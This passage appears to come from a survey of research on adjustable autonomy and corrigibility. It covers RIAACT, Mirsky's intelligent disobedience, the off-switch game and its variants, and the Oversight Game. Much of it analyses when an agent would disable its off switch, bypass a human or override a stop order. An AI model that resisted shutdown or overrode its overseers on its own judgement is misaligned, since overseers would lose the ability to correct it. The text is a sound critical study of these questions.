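The experiment measured computation and provides little evidence about safety. Scerri and colleagues don't report how often a constraint changed what Friday did, how much the constraints reduced expected utility, or whether users later regretted any of them. Pooling all users' constraints also made the effect on planning larger than it would have been for any one user's Friday.

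### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee depends on which outcomes the model lists as possible, but not on the probabilities it assigns to them. The ban still holds if the chance of ending up at noon is actually 40 percent instead of 5. This is an advantage over the rest of the transfer-of-control model, where a wrong estimate of the user's reply time can make Friday wait far too long.

But the guarantee doesn't hold if the list omits a possible event. If the designer assumed that only this Friday could move the meeting, and a colleague's Friday then moves it to noon, the proof doesn't apply. A cautious designer might give every conceivable event a tiny probability, but then almost every action has some chance of leading to a forbidden state, and the agent may have no permitted action. The designer therefore has to decide which events are too unlikely to include, and the user who writes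 the ban probably doesn't know which ones were left out.

A constraint also has to describe the harm using features that the agent represents. Users could ban noon meetings because the MDP contained the meeting time. A user who wanted Friday never to embarrass her in front of her director could not have expressed that constraint unless the state recorded something about embarrassment, or at least about who was attending. *Dont-disturb* has the same weakness. An agent told that every file must be on tape or still exist could obey by erasing a document's contents and keeping the empty file, which would free as much disk space as deleting it.

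In Weld and Etzioni's static world, an agent that has run out of safe actions can always do nothing. But Friday works in an office that changes without any action from the agent. Time passes and people are waiting, so in some states every choice, including doing nothing, may break a ban.

In that situation the algorithm gives poor guidance. It marks a state only as forbidden or not, and Scerri and colleagues explain that they don't record which bans a policy breaks because they regard all violations as equally bad. They also don't record the probability of a violation. Suppose Friday has two options left, one with a 1 percent chance of breaking a ban and one that is certain to break it. Both count as forbidden, so if they meet the same requirements, the algorithm picks the one with the higher expected utility, which may be the certain violation. This hardly matters for a lunchtime meeting,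 but one would want an agent that can do serious damage to minimize the risk when it can't eliminate it.

### Limits enforced from outside the agent

Bradshaw's group at IHMC took another approach with KAoS, a set of services for governing software agents by policy. (A policy here is a rule that people set for agents, not the table of actions that solves an MDP.) Some KAoS policies permit or forbid an action, and others require an action or waive the requirement. These correspond roughly to the forbidden and required actions of Pynadath and Tambe. The main difference is that KAoS enforces its policies with separate software, which can block an agent's action without the agent's cooperation or any change to its code.

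In the example with the noon meeting, such a guard would let Friday postpone to 11:45, since no policy forbids that. If the user was still missing then, the guard would block the postponement to noon, and Friday would have no permitted action while her colleagues waited in the room. The MDP algorithm avoids this because it looks ahead. But the guard doesn't rely on Friday's model. If a designer had wrongly left noon out of the possible results of a postponement, Friday's planning would miss the danger, but the guard could still stop the action when Friday tried it.

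A system could combine the two methods, with the agent planning around its constraints and a guard checking each action as a backstop. Neither method would prevent a colleague from moving the meeting to noon, because the user's rules apply only to her own agent.

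## When the person in control may be wrong

The planner in Electric Elves treated a user's answer as correct, so the main risk in asking her was that she might not reply. That is reasonable when the question is whether she will attend her own meeting, but less so when a fire commander is directing ten engines from a map. The commander sees more of the city than any one crew, but can't see what each crew sees. When Tambe's group extended its research from offices to disaster response, it found that people sometimes made their teams perform worse.

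### Fire engines that did better without a commander

Schurr, Marecki and colleagues (2005), in *The Future of Disaster Response*, tested a system called DEFACTO in a simulated city where fires spread from building to building. A program controlled each fire engine, and the programs could divide the fires among themselves or pass decisions to a human commander. The experiment compared four strategies:

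| Strategy | Who assigns engines to fires |
|---|---|
| A_T | the team of agents, without a person |
| H | the commander, from the start |
| AH | each agent for itself, passing to the commander any task it can't do at once |
| A_T H | the team of agents, passing to the commander only what the whole team has failed to settle |

Three volunteers each played the commander with teams of 4, 6 and 10 engines under the three strategies that involve a person. Each volunteer did three 15-minute runs of every combination, which took about nine hours including two hours of training.

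With four engines, the agents saved about 50 buildings by themselves and generally saved more with a human commander. With ten engines, two of the three volunteers did worse under every strategy that involved them than the agents did alone. Under both mixed strategies, two volunteers also saved fewer buildings with six engines than with four, although the agents alone saved more as the team grew. The group had concluded from an earlier study that human involvement always helped.

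Schurr and colleagues explain the result for large teams by a limit on how many agents one person can direct. Suppose an engine saves ten buildings under the commander's direction and six under its own program, and the commander can direct at most five engines. Leaving delays aside, strategy H saves 40 buildings with four engines, while the agents alone save 24. With ten engines, H saves 50 and the agents alone save 60. The model therefore predicts that a more skilled commander remains useful in larger teams, but that agents acting alone eventually do better than any commander as the team grows.

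In the model, extra engines may stop helping but don't do harm, so it doesn't explain the drop at six engines. Schurr and colleagues left that question open. With three volunteers and three runs per combination, chance could account for some of the drop. The experiment shows that a person can lower a team's performance, but not how often the person was wrong, because the score doesn't separate bad orders from late ones.

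Their remedy was to choose a strategy for each person. One could test the commander alone with four engines, compare the score with the agents', and use the difference to choose a strategy for larger teams. In extreme cases, the agents would exclude the commander altogether. But Schurr and colleagues write that people must be allowed to make some decisions for moral or political reasons, and choosing a strategy by the number of buildings saved does not account for those reasons.

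### Resolving a disagreement before a deadline

Excluding the commander loses good orders along with bad ones. A more selective agent would question only the orders that look wrong. Asimov's Second Law has this form: a robot must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law's ban on harming people. Schurr, Varakantham and colleagues (2007), in *Asimovian Multiagents*, apply both laws to mixed teams of people and agents, after unexpected failures in such teams. They identify three difficulties: Asimov wrote about one robot and one human, "harm" needs a concrete definition in each system, and neither the agents nor the people have perfect information. They concentrate on the imperfect information, and argue that an agent has to detect and overcome the resulting uncertainty while still keeping to the laws. An agent that only suspects an order is harmful therefore has to address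 its uncertainty as well as decide whether to obey.

Finding out whether the person in control is wrong takes time, which is a problem in a fire. *RIAACT* (Resolving Inconsistencies with Adjustable Autonomy in Continuous Time; Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) treats this as a planning problem. Its model records who has control of a decision, whether that party has decided, and whether the other party agrees. If the agents expect the commander's order to lower the team's reward substantially, they can carry it out anyway or spend time trying to resolve the disagreement.

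In the main example, a decision by the human commander saves 7.5 of ten buildings if the agents agree with it and 6 if they don't. The paper prints these two figures in reverse, but that would make settling a disagreement harmful, which contradicts the rest of the model. A decision by the agents saves 6 buildings if the commander agrees and 5 if not. A decision carried out after the deadline saves none.

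The agents should therefore question the commander's order only if

P(resolving it in time) × 7.5 > 6

which requires a probability above 80 percent. For the agents' own decisions, when the commander disagrees, the threshold is 5/6, or 83 percent. Suppose a discussion takes nine seconds on average, with a standard deviation of five. Allowing half a second to carry out the decision, the agents need a little over 14 seconds to have an 83 percent chance of finishing. The planner's own figure was 14.8.

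These thresholds are high because agents that start a discussion in this model can't abandon it. The group's 2009 version of RIAACT allows actions to be interrupted. Suppose there is an even chance of settling the matter in time. Without interruption, questioning the order is worth 0.5 × 7.5 = 3.75, less than the 6 from obeying at once, so the agents should obey. If they can break off at the last moment and carry out the original order, questioning it is worth 0.5 × 7.5 + 0.5 × 6 = 6.75. As long as the discussion has no other downside, they should always question the order first.

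RIAACT treats time as continuous so that agents can time transfers of control precisely. In the same example, the agents should leave a decision with the commander until 3.6 seconds before the deadline and then take it back. A planner that works in five-second steps can't represent that moment, and one that works in tenths of a second needs fifty times as many steps. RIAACT instead gives each state a value that varies continuously with the time remaining. The agents also commit jointly to resolving a disagreement, so that six fire engines don't all ask the commander about the same order.

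Schurr and colleagues tested RIAACT in DEFACTO with six engines and a simulated commander. Half of the agents' objections were useful. Over 50 runs for each setting, RIAACT saved more buildings than always accepting the commander's order or always rejecting it. Its advantage shrank as discussions took longer, but was still statistically significant when discussions averaged 12 seconds with a standard deviation of two. This is puzzling because the simulation's deadline was 8.7 seconds away, and such a discussion has only about a 5 percent chance of finishing by then.

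RIAACT also assumes that a completed discussion always ends in agreement and that agreement always improves the decision. The model doesn't distinguish a commander who changes an order because the agents point out a blocked road from one who gives in because the agents keep objecting. A simulated commander doesn't get worn down, so the experiment couldn't reveal the difference.

A separate DEFACTO test suggests that more information can change people's orders considerably. Twenty people who knew the University of Southern California's campus used a flat map to assign fire engines to two burning buildings. When they then saw the same scene in three dimensions, 90 percent changed their assignments. The test doesn't show that the new assignments were better, but it supports telling people what the map leaves out before concluding that they are mistaken.

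### Obey, ask again, delay or refuse

An agent that doubts an order can obey it, ask again and explain the doubt, delay carrying it out, or refuse even if the person repeats it. RIAACT lets the agent obey or ask again, with some delay while the discussion lasts, but has no action for refusing outright.

The best response to an order depends heavily on the order itself. For example, a blind person might tell a guide robot to cross the road in front of a car, or an operator might tell an agent to stop, for reasons the agent can't see.

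| Response | Guide robot told to cross | Agent told to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | The user may be killed. | The agent may lose some work needlessly. |
| Ask again | The user learns about the car, provided the robot stays at the kerb. | The operator can explain, provided the agent stops before asking. |
| Delay | The car passes, and the robot can then cross. | Whatever the operator wanted to prevent may happen. |
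| Refuse | The user is safe, but stranded if the robot's sensor is faulty. | The operator has lost control of the agent. |

The guide robot should wait, tell its user about the car, and cross when the road is clear. It doesn't have to be sure the order is mistaken. If crossing at once is worth 1 and a collision is worth −10,000, the robot should wait whenever the chance of a collision is above about one in 10,000. It rarely needs to refuse outright, because the danger lasts only a few seconds.

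The other agent should stop and then ask. Holding still is the safest first move for both agents, though the guide robot has to disobey an order to do it and the other agent has to obey one. Some machines can't safely stop immediately, such as a car on a motorway. For them, an order to stop has to mean reaching a safe state, much as the semi-autonomous car pulls over when its driver fails to take control.

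The order to stop is also evidence. Suppose there is a hidden danger one time in 1,000, and the operator orders a stop in 90 percent of dangerous cases and 1 percent of safe ones. Before the order, the agent should put the chance of danger at 0.1 percent. Afterwards, it should put it at

0.001 × 0.9 / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 8 percent

If a needless stop loses 10 and carrying on into danger loses 1,000, then stopping loses about 9 on average and carrying on loses about 83. The agent should stop even though the operator is probably wrong.

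But this reasoning depends on what the agent believes about the operator. If it thinks the operator orders a stop in 20 percent of safe cases, it will put the chance of danger after an order at under half a percent. The expected loss is then about 4.5 for carrying on and almost 10 for stopping, so an agent that maximises expected utility will ignore the order, even if it has badly underestimated the operator. In the off-switch game, a robot also has less reason to defer to a human it considers irrational.

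### The case for refusal

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that designers should let cooperative agents override instructions in some circumstances. The paper's model is the guide dog, which learns to refuse an order to walk into traffic. The dog is valuable because it perceives things its handler doesn't, and a dog that always obeyed would be useless when this matters most. The same holds for a remotely operated robot that detects an obstacle its operator can't see.

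Mirsky describes the decision to disobey in five steps, using a framework she developed with Peter Stone. The agent keeps a standing objective, such as the handler's safety. It interprets the immediate order, infers the plan behind it, and checks whether that plan is consistent with both the order and the standing objective. If it isn't, the agent mediates, which may mean proposing an alternative, asking for clarification or, if necessary, overriding the order.

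An agent that infers the person's plan can object early. Mirsky's example is a guide robot whose handler asks for a turn that is safe in itself but leads to a crossing the handler can't manage. By suggesting another route at the turn, the robot avoids a confrontation at the kerb and still gets the handler to the destination. Earlier work on command rejection dealt mainly with whether to carry out the order at hand.

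Disobedience takes different forms as an agent's autonomy increases. On Mirsky's scale from 0 to 5, a robot vacuum at level 2 might refuse to keep cleaning when a small animal is in its path. At level 3, an agent might briefly take control from a person. At level 4, a warehouse robot might break through its fence to remove explosives from a fire, and at level 5, an agent might reject its whole mission. Mirsky considers disobedience at levels 4 and 5 largely beyond current systems. It goes much further than the guide dog's refusal to leave the kerb, because the warehouse robot acts outside the limits people set for it, while the dog only declines to act.

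Mirsky counts Electric Elves as an early example at level 1 because it rescheduled meetings when users were unavailable. This uses the term too loosely, since Friday acted when its user had said nothing and was built to accept any answer she gave. An agent needs separate justifications for acting without an answer and for overruling one.

Under the proposal, research should begin in settings where the agent and its human teammates fully share their objectives. Designers should clearly define where the agent may act on its own, and should keep ultimate control over its actions. The agent may therefore disobey its user, but only within rules set by its designers.

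### The case against letting the agent judge

The guide dog example is persuasive because the dog and its handler clearly both want to avoid the car. But people overseeing an AI system may be checking, among other things, whether its objectives are right. If an agent's objective is mistaken, attempts to correct the agent will conflict with that objective, and the consistency check in Mirsky's model will flag those attempts as errors. Assuming shared objectives is a sensible way to begin research, but it excludes the case in which refusal would be most dangerous.

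An agent can also mistake a difference in values for an error. Mirsky and colleagues note that people can legitimately rank values differently, so disagreement need not indicate an error. For example, a commander might send fire engines to a hospital when the agents calculate that the engines would save more buildings elsewhere. RIAACT would treat the order as lowering the team's reward, but the commander may care about something the reward leaves out.

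An order that looks destructive can have a good reason. In Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009), the engineer David Woods gives the example of a robot that shouldn't drive off a ledge unless a human needs it to. A robot that always refused would be protected from careless operators, but it would also disobey an operator who had decided to sacrifice it.

Mirsky also warns that someone might turn an agent's ability to disobey against its own safeguards, much as users already get around language models' safeguards by presenting harmful requests as fiction. For instance, an attacker might convince an agent that obeying its operator's order to stop would endanger people. Mirsky concludes that such agents need a second layer of protection around the mechanism for disobeying.

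Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, takes much of this judgement away from the agent. It requires Microsoft's models to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Neither requirement would make a guide robot walk into traffic, because staying at the kerb only means failing the task of crossing. But the agent told to stop would have to stop, no matter how confident it was that the operator was mistaken, and the warehouse robot would have to stay behind its fence.

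This is risky, because operators do give mistaken orders, and the explosives in the warehouse might go off. Designers can reduce the risk by writing exceptions in advance, such as permission to leave through a particular gate when the fire alarm sounds. Mirsky's restrictions would allow the same exception, since the designers would have defined it. The two approaches differ in an emergency that nobody foresaw, where intelligent disobedience relies on the agent's judgement and Microsoft accepts in its draft that the task may fail.

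## The off-switch game compared with the transfer-of-control model

An agent can avoid being stopped without refusing an order if it disables its off switch before anyone gives one. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small mathematical model to find out when an agent would have a reason to do this. In this model, as in the transfer-of-control model, the agent chooses whether to decide alone or let a person decide, so both models can be applied to the same example.

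### The moves and the incentive to wait

The game has a robot, a human and one action, which is worth some amount U to the human. She knows U but can't write down a complete description of what she wants, so the robot is uncertain about it. The robot's goal is nevertheless to get her as much utility as possible. It moves first and has three choices:

- It can act at once and bypass her, for instance by disabling the switch. This is worth U.
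- It can tell her what it would like to do and wait for her response.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

In the off-switch game, the robot can act, switch itself off, or wait for the human to decide. If it waits, the human can either switch it off, which is worth 0, or let it go ahead, which is worth U, the action's utility to the human. Horvitz's LookOut had much the same three options, since it could act, do nothing, or ask the user first.

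The robot's incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of its best alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}

Here E is the expected value given the robot's beliefs, and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. If Δ is positive, the robot should leave the off switch enabled.

Suppose the robot believes the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2. A human who never makes mistakes would allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting for her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Δ is therefore 6 − 2 = 4, which is the expected harm she prevents (0.4 × 10).

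Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' first theorem generalises this. If the human is rational, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Even if the robot is 99 percent sure the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9. The reasoning is the same as for the value of information, where a free answer can't leave a decision maker worse off on average.

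The robot has a reason to wait for the human only if it is uncertain about U and treats her choice as evidence about U. If it models her as a random event that cuts the power half the time, waiting is worth only 0.5 × 2 = 1, and it should protect itself from her. If it is sure the action is worth +10, it gains nothing by waiting, and it loses if there is any chance that she will stop it by mistake.

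### When the human makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Offering the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has good information about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it.

Suppose, in the numerical example, that the human makes the wrong choice with probability e. Waiting is then worth

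0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

which is more than 2 only while e is below 0.4. This limit is also the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. Because a mistake in either direction loses the same amount here, the robot should defer to anyone who errs less often than it does.

In the second theorem, the human's error rate can depend on what is at stake. The theorem assumes that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ²:

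Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

The slope π′(U) measures how quickly the human becomes more willing to allow an action as its value rises. The first term is large if the robot is uncertain about U and her choices follow U closely. P(correction) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess, and the second term is the average loss if she overruled it at random with that probability.

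Take a mean of 2 and compare two humans. One never errs. The other is careless about small things, and allows an action worth 5 only 73 percent of the time but an action worth 20 about 98 percent of the time. The robot's incentive to wait is then:

| Standard deviation of the robot's belief | Human who never errs | Careless human |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 (the same spread as in the ±10 example) | 2.99 | 2.03 |
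| 1 | 0.01 | −0.76 |

In the off-switch game, a robot that is unsure whether its action would benefit the human should wait for the human's decision, even if the human is careless. If the robot is fairly sure, it should act without waiting for a careless human, just as a self-driving car shouldn't let a toddler switch it off.

A designer might respond by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this makes the robot less useful, and that the loss grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. But overconfidence makes a robot hard to correct. If the robot in the example wrongly put the chance of a good action at 95 percent, it would bypass any human who errs more than 5 percent of the time. A human who errs 10 percent of the time would then get an average payoff of 2 instead of 5. Similarly, an agent in the transfer-of-control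 model that overrates its own decisions never asks the human.

### The same example with a wait cost

In the terms of the transfer-of-control model, the robot's decision quality in the example is 2 and the human's is 6 − 10e. If waiting for her reduces the value by c on average, the robot should ask when

6 − 10e − c > 2

This is the older comparison between leaving the decision with the user (H) and deciding alone (A). With c = 1, the robot should ask only if the user errs less than 30 percent of the time. With c = 4, it should not ask even if she never errs.

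The first theorem therefore fails when waiting reduces the payoff. If the human is perfect and the action is worth either +10 or −10, asking is best only when the chance that the action is good lies between c/10 and 1 − c/10, where c is the loss from waiting. With c = 2, that is between 20 and 80 percent, close to LookOut's range of 25 to 80 percent. The robot in the table with a standard deviation of 1 has an incentive of only 0.01, so the loss from almost any delay would outweigh it. In both models, an agent that gets better at predicting what people want will ask them less.

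The quantity Δ also fits into the older rule for taking control back, where it is the difference between the human's decision quality and the robot's. The robot should wait until

response rate × Δ = W′(T)

where W′(T) is the rate at which wait costs are growing at time T. Suppose she answers in five minutes on average, at a rate of 0.2 per minute, and the wait cost is the exponential one from the earlier example. If she never errs, the robot should give her 3.3 minutes. If she errs 10 percent of the time, it should give her 2.3 minutes, and if she errs 25 percent of the time or more, it shouldn't ask.

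*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) examines the assumptions that feedback is free, that the human is rational, and that the game lasts one round. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader framework in which a robot learns a person's goals by interacting with her.) A robot that stays on can keep learning and acting, so a mistaken shutdown loses more in a longer game. If the robot's future work in the example is worth 5 and switching it off ends that work too, acting is worth 7 and waiting is worth 9 − 11e. The highest error rate at which the robot should still defer then drops from 40 to 18 percent.

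### What each model leaves out

| | Transfer-of-control model | Off-switch game |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the person's decision | The designer supplies it | It follows from the robot's belief about U and how closely her choices track U |
| What the person does | Makes the decision | Allows or stops an action that the robot proposes |
| Stopping the agent | No such move | She can press the switch, unless the robot has disabled it |
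| Time | Costs build up until somebody decides | No time passes |
| If nobody answers | The agent can wait, postpone, ask somebody else or decide | This cannot happen |

The off-switch game is somewhat more consistent because it derives the human's decision quality from the robot's belief about the action. Suppose new evidence raises the chance of a good action from 60 to 90 percent. Acting is now worth 8 and asking a perfect human is worth 9, so the robot should still ask if asking is free. In the transfer-of-control model, a designer could raise the agent's quality to 8 but forget to raise the human's from 6, and the agent would then stop consulting a human who is never wrong. Scerri and colleagues leave the designer to find the probabilities behind each figure. This is an advantage in practice, because the designer can estimate a person's decision quality from her record. In the game,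 the robot needs a belief about how much she would value an action, which nobody can observe directly.

In the older transfer-of-control model, the person can't interrupt the agent once it has control, so there is no off switch for the agent to disable. In the off-switch game, the robot gets the same payoff whether it goes ahead without asking or cuts the wire to its off switch. This makes no difference when the robot takes only one action, but a real robot that cuts the wire also prevents people from stopping its later actions.

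Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another gap in their model, which is that the robot can learn about U only from whether the human presses the switch. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide by itself. Suppose investigating always finds the right answer but lowers utility by 0.5. Investigating is then worth 5.5, while deferring to a human who errs 10 percent of the time is worth 5. *The Veto Variable* (2026) accordingly treats deference as depending on what else the agent can find out and on how accurate its uncertainty is.

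According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Carey argues for systems whose obedience to a shutdown command depends on weaker assumptions than in the off-switch game, where it depends on the robot's entire set of beliefs about what people want. An example of a weaker assumption is that one small verified module is correct.

### What silence means

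In the transfer-of-control model, if the human doesn't respond, the decision stays open until the agent takes it back, and the agent learns nothing about the right answer from the silence.

The off-switch game has no silence, so a designer who builds a real version has to say what silence means. If the robot goes ahead unless somebody presses the switch, silence is permission. If it needs explicit approval, silence is refusal. Suppose the human never errs but is away half the time. Leaving wait costs aside, the results are:

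| If nobody answers | Action has a 60 percent chance of being good | Action has a 40 percent chance of being good |
|---|---|---|
| The robot goes ahead | 4 | 1 |
| The robot stays off | 3 | 2 |
| The robot follows its own estimate | 4 | 2 |

The older model's rule, in the last row, does at least as well as either fixed rule if the robot's estimate is right. If the robot estimates the chance at 60 percent when it is really 40, it will go ahead and get 1, while a robot that treats silence as refusal gets 2 whatever its estimate. Treating silence as refusal gives up some value when the estimate is right but limits the damage when it is wrong. This makes it a poor choice when a meeting is about to start, but a better one when the action can't be undone.

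The robot can also learn from the human not pressing the off switch. If she is always at the switch and never errs, the robot can infer that the action is good. If she never errs but is there only half the time, an action that started with a 60 percent chance of being good rises only to 75 percent. A robot that doesn't allow for her absence will be too confident that she approves.

### Two kinds of mistake

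Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumption of a normal distribution. In their version, the robot's belief can have any shape, and the human chooses correctly with a probability that may differ between good and bad actions. They show that the robot's best move depends on just five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the human's chance of choosing correctly in each case. Waiting is worth

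P(good) × P(she allows it | good) × (average value if good) + P(bad) × P(she allows it | bad) × (average value if bad)

For the example with a single error rate, this again gives 6 − 10e. The second half of the printed theorem has a misprint, using the chance that she stops a bad action instead of the chance that she allows it. With the misprint, waiting would be worth 2 − 2e and could never beat acting. The proof contains the correct formula.

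The robot has a reason to disable the switch only if the human sometimes stops good actions. If she stops good actions with probability x and allows bad ones with probability y, waiting is worth 6 − 6x − 4y. When x = 0, waiting is worth at least as much as acting alone, because even if she approves everything (y = 1), it is worth 2, the same as acting.

An overseer who approves nearly everything gives the robot no such reason, but also provides little protection. The testers who caught about 14 percent of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment were close to being such overseers. If they never blocked a safe command, they would raise the value in the example only from 2 to about 2.5, and a wait cost of 0.6 would outweigh that gain.

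Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that Wängberg and colleagues unrealistically represent an irrational human as one who minimises her own utility, and that the robot in that version never learns what she prefers. In their own version, the human sends the robot examples of her choices, such as which of two amounts of butter she prefers in a risotto, and is more likely to choose wrongly when the options are nearly equal. The robot uses these choices to estimate her utility before it decides whether to defer. They also analyse the case where sending a message carries a penalty, which brings back a feature of the older transfer-of-control work, the burden on the person who answers.

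*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) extends the off-switch game to several agents, again with a probability that the human acts rationally. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, ask whether agents that would each defer to people when alone would still defer in a group. Scerri and colleagues' earlier model already included teams, but it took the harm to teammates as given and didn't treat the other agents as players with their own choices.

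### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. That assumption doesn't hold for agents such as the guide robot that detects a car its user can't see. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let the human and the robot each observe only part of the situation. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, calls this version the most general variant of the game and builds on it.

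Garber and colleagues' main example is an assistant that may run some code to delete files. The human knows whether her computer has version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code is of an old type, made for version 1.0, or a new type, made for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
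| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human can base her decision only on her version. She stops it on version 1.0, where the average result is −1, and allows it on version 2.0, where the average is +2, for an overall expected value of 1. The expected value rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs old code immediately, which gives −1 at worst, and waits only when the code is new. The human can then stop new code on version 1.0 and allow it on version 2.0.

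Even though the human here is perfectly rational and wants the same thing as the assistant, the best plan has the assistant bypass her in half the cases. Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer if its observations add nothing to the human's, and that it never needs to defer if her observations add nothing to its own.

Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. A second example has three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two types of code. If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always wait, for an expected value of 1. If she can see the whole number, the assistant should run the first type of code without waiting and wait only with the second, for an expected value of 4/3. Always waiting would then be worth 7/6. Her extra knowledge makes her more useful with the second type,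 and she can tell that the code is of that type only if the assistant doesn't also wait with the first.

In this variant, as with Friday and its user in Electric Elves, the assistant and the person each know things the other doesn't. The older model reduced both sides' knowledge to two quality figures, which left out the possibility that a request for a decision also tells the person something. The most direct remedy is for the assistant to tell the person everything it has observed, since it can then always defer to her. But if it can send only a short message, communication can also make it defer less. Garber and colleagues also assume that messages and answers carry no penalty and arrive immediately, whereas in the fire simulations, a discussion between the agents and their commander could use up the time left before the deadline.

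### The Oversight Game

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, which they revised in 2026, restore more of the older model. They take a trained agent whose own policy stays fixed and add a layer that decides when a human should check it. At each step the agent proposes an action. An AI player chooses *play* (go ahead) or *ask*, and at the same moment a human player chooses *trust* or *oversee*:

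| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays | The action runs | The action runs |
| AI asks | The action runs | The human can replace the action or shut the agent down |

The human cannot override an AI that plays. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to study what would lead an AI to defer when nobody can force it to.

Like the transfer-of-control model, this generalization of the off-switch game includes sequences of decisions, a penalty for asking, and a human who may not be paying attention. It also adds a penalty for overseeing. The original off-switch game is the special case with a single decision, a human who always oversees, and no correction except shutdown. However, the AI defers for a different reason here. It asks because it has learned that asking is beneficial in some states, and it doesn't need to be uncertain about what the human wants.

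If the AI asks and the human pays no attention, the action runs at once, as it would if the AI treated silence as permission. The AI can't wait longer, postpone the action, or ask someone else.

The simultaneous choice creates a problem that the older model didn't have. Suppose the running example is one step of this game, the human never errs when she oversees, and asking and overseeing each cost 1. Both players receive:

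| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays | 2 | 1 |
| AI asks | 1 | 4 |

The best outcome is for the AI to ask and the human to oversee. But if the human always trusts, the AI loses by asking, and if the AI always plays, the human loses by overseeing. Playing and trusting is therefore also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Friday's user didn't have to guess whether Friday would ask, because she could wait for a question.

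### The conditions of the theorems

In their first theorem, Overman and Bayati prove that if the AI gains by switching from *ask* to *play* in some state, the human does not lose, provided two conditions hold. First, the game must be a Markov potential game, meaning that a single shared function gives exactly how much either player gains or loses when only that player changes strategy. Second, the part of the human's value outside that function must not fall when the AI stops asking, which rules out a human who benefits from the questions themselves.

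The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the two players identical rewards, as in the experiments. The theorem is then almost trivial, because anything that benefits one player benefits the other. Overman and Bayati also describe a case with different rewards, in which the human can only shut the agent down and values its work at least as much as the AI does. This excludes the most worrying case, where the AI values continuing more than the human does.

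A weaker guarantee holds for players whose rewards differ by a small private amount, at most κ per step. If the AI gains by playing, the human loses no more than 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for future rewards. With γ at 0.99, a private difference of 0.1 per step allows a loss of up to 40.

The second theorem shows that if any joint strategies never lead to an unsafe action, one of them has the lowest total penalty for asking and overseeing, and neither player can reduce that penalty by a change that keeps the pair safe. It does not show that two learners will find this strategy. The third theorem shows that if each correction loses at most ε on the agent's original task, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ).

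### Lava and a smart lock

In the first experiment, an agent learned to cross a 10-by-12 grid by the shortest paths. Overman and Bayati then put lava in three places on those paths. The human could recognise danger but didn't know the way to the goal, so each correction was a random safe move. The penalty was 50 for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. During training, the rate of violations fell from about 15 percent to zero, and the rates at which the agent asked and the human oversaw both fell from about half of steps to 28 percent.

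In another run, asking lowered the AI's payoff by 0.05 and overseeing lowered the human's by 0.5. The AI then asked at about 40 percent of steps and the human oversaw at about 32 percent, so some requests went unattended, but there were still no violations. The theory does not guarantee this result, because with private differences of up to 0.5 its bound allows a loss of 200, four times the penalty for entering lava.

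The second experiment used 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a set of test scenarios for AI agents that use software tools. In one task, a user asks an assistant to give her party guests access to her smart lock from 8 p.m. The assistant might misread the guest list, or grant permanent access because she gave no end time. Two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters played the AI and the human, and each learned independently, using the shared reward.

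On 30 tasks that Overman and Bayati kept out of training, the AI asked at about 99 percent of risky steps and 4 percent of safe ones. The simulated human oversaw at almost 100 percent of risky steps and 3 percent of safe ones. For the smart lock, the expected reward is −32 if the AI never asks and about −18 if it always asks. Overman and Bayati give about 21 for asking only at the two risky steps, but this seems to undercount the penalties for asking and overseeing. Counting them the same way as for always asking gives between 10 and 13, still by far the best of the three.

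Both models had written instructions to intervene when a task was ambiguous or risky, and before training they already did so at roughly 85 percent of risky steps. Training mostly taught them to stop intervening at safe steps, where they had initially intervened 40 to 50 percent of the time. Starting with frequent asking and oversight probably also helped them avoid the worse equilibrium, in which the AI never asks and the human never oversees.

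Overman and Bayati simulated the human and left tests with real people to future work. At every step, the simulated human chose at the same moment as the AI, so the AI never had to learn how long to wait for an answer.

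## How far the earlier research anticipated the off-switch problem

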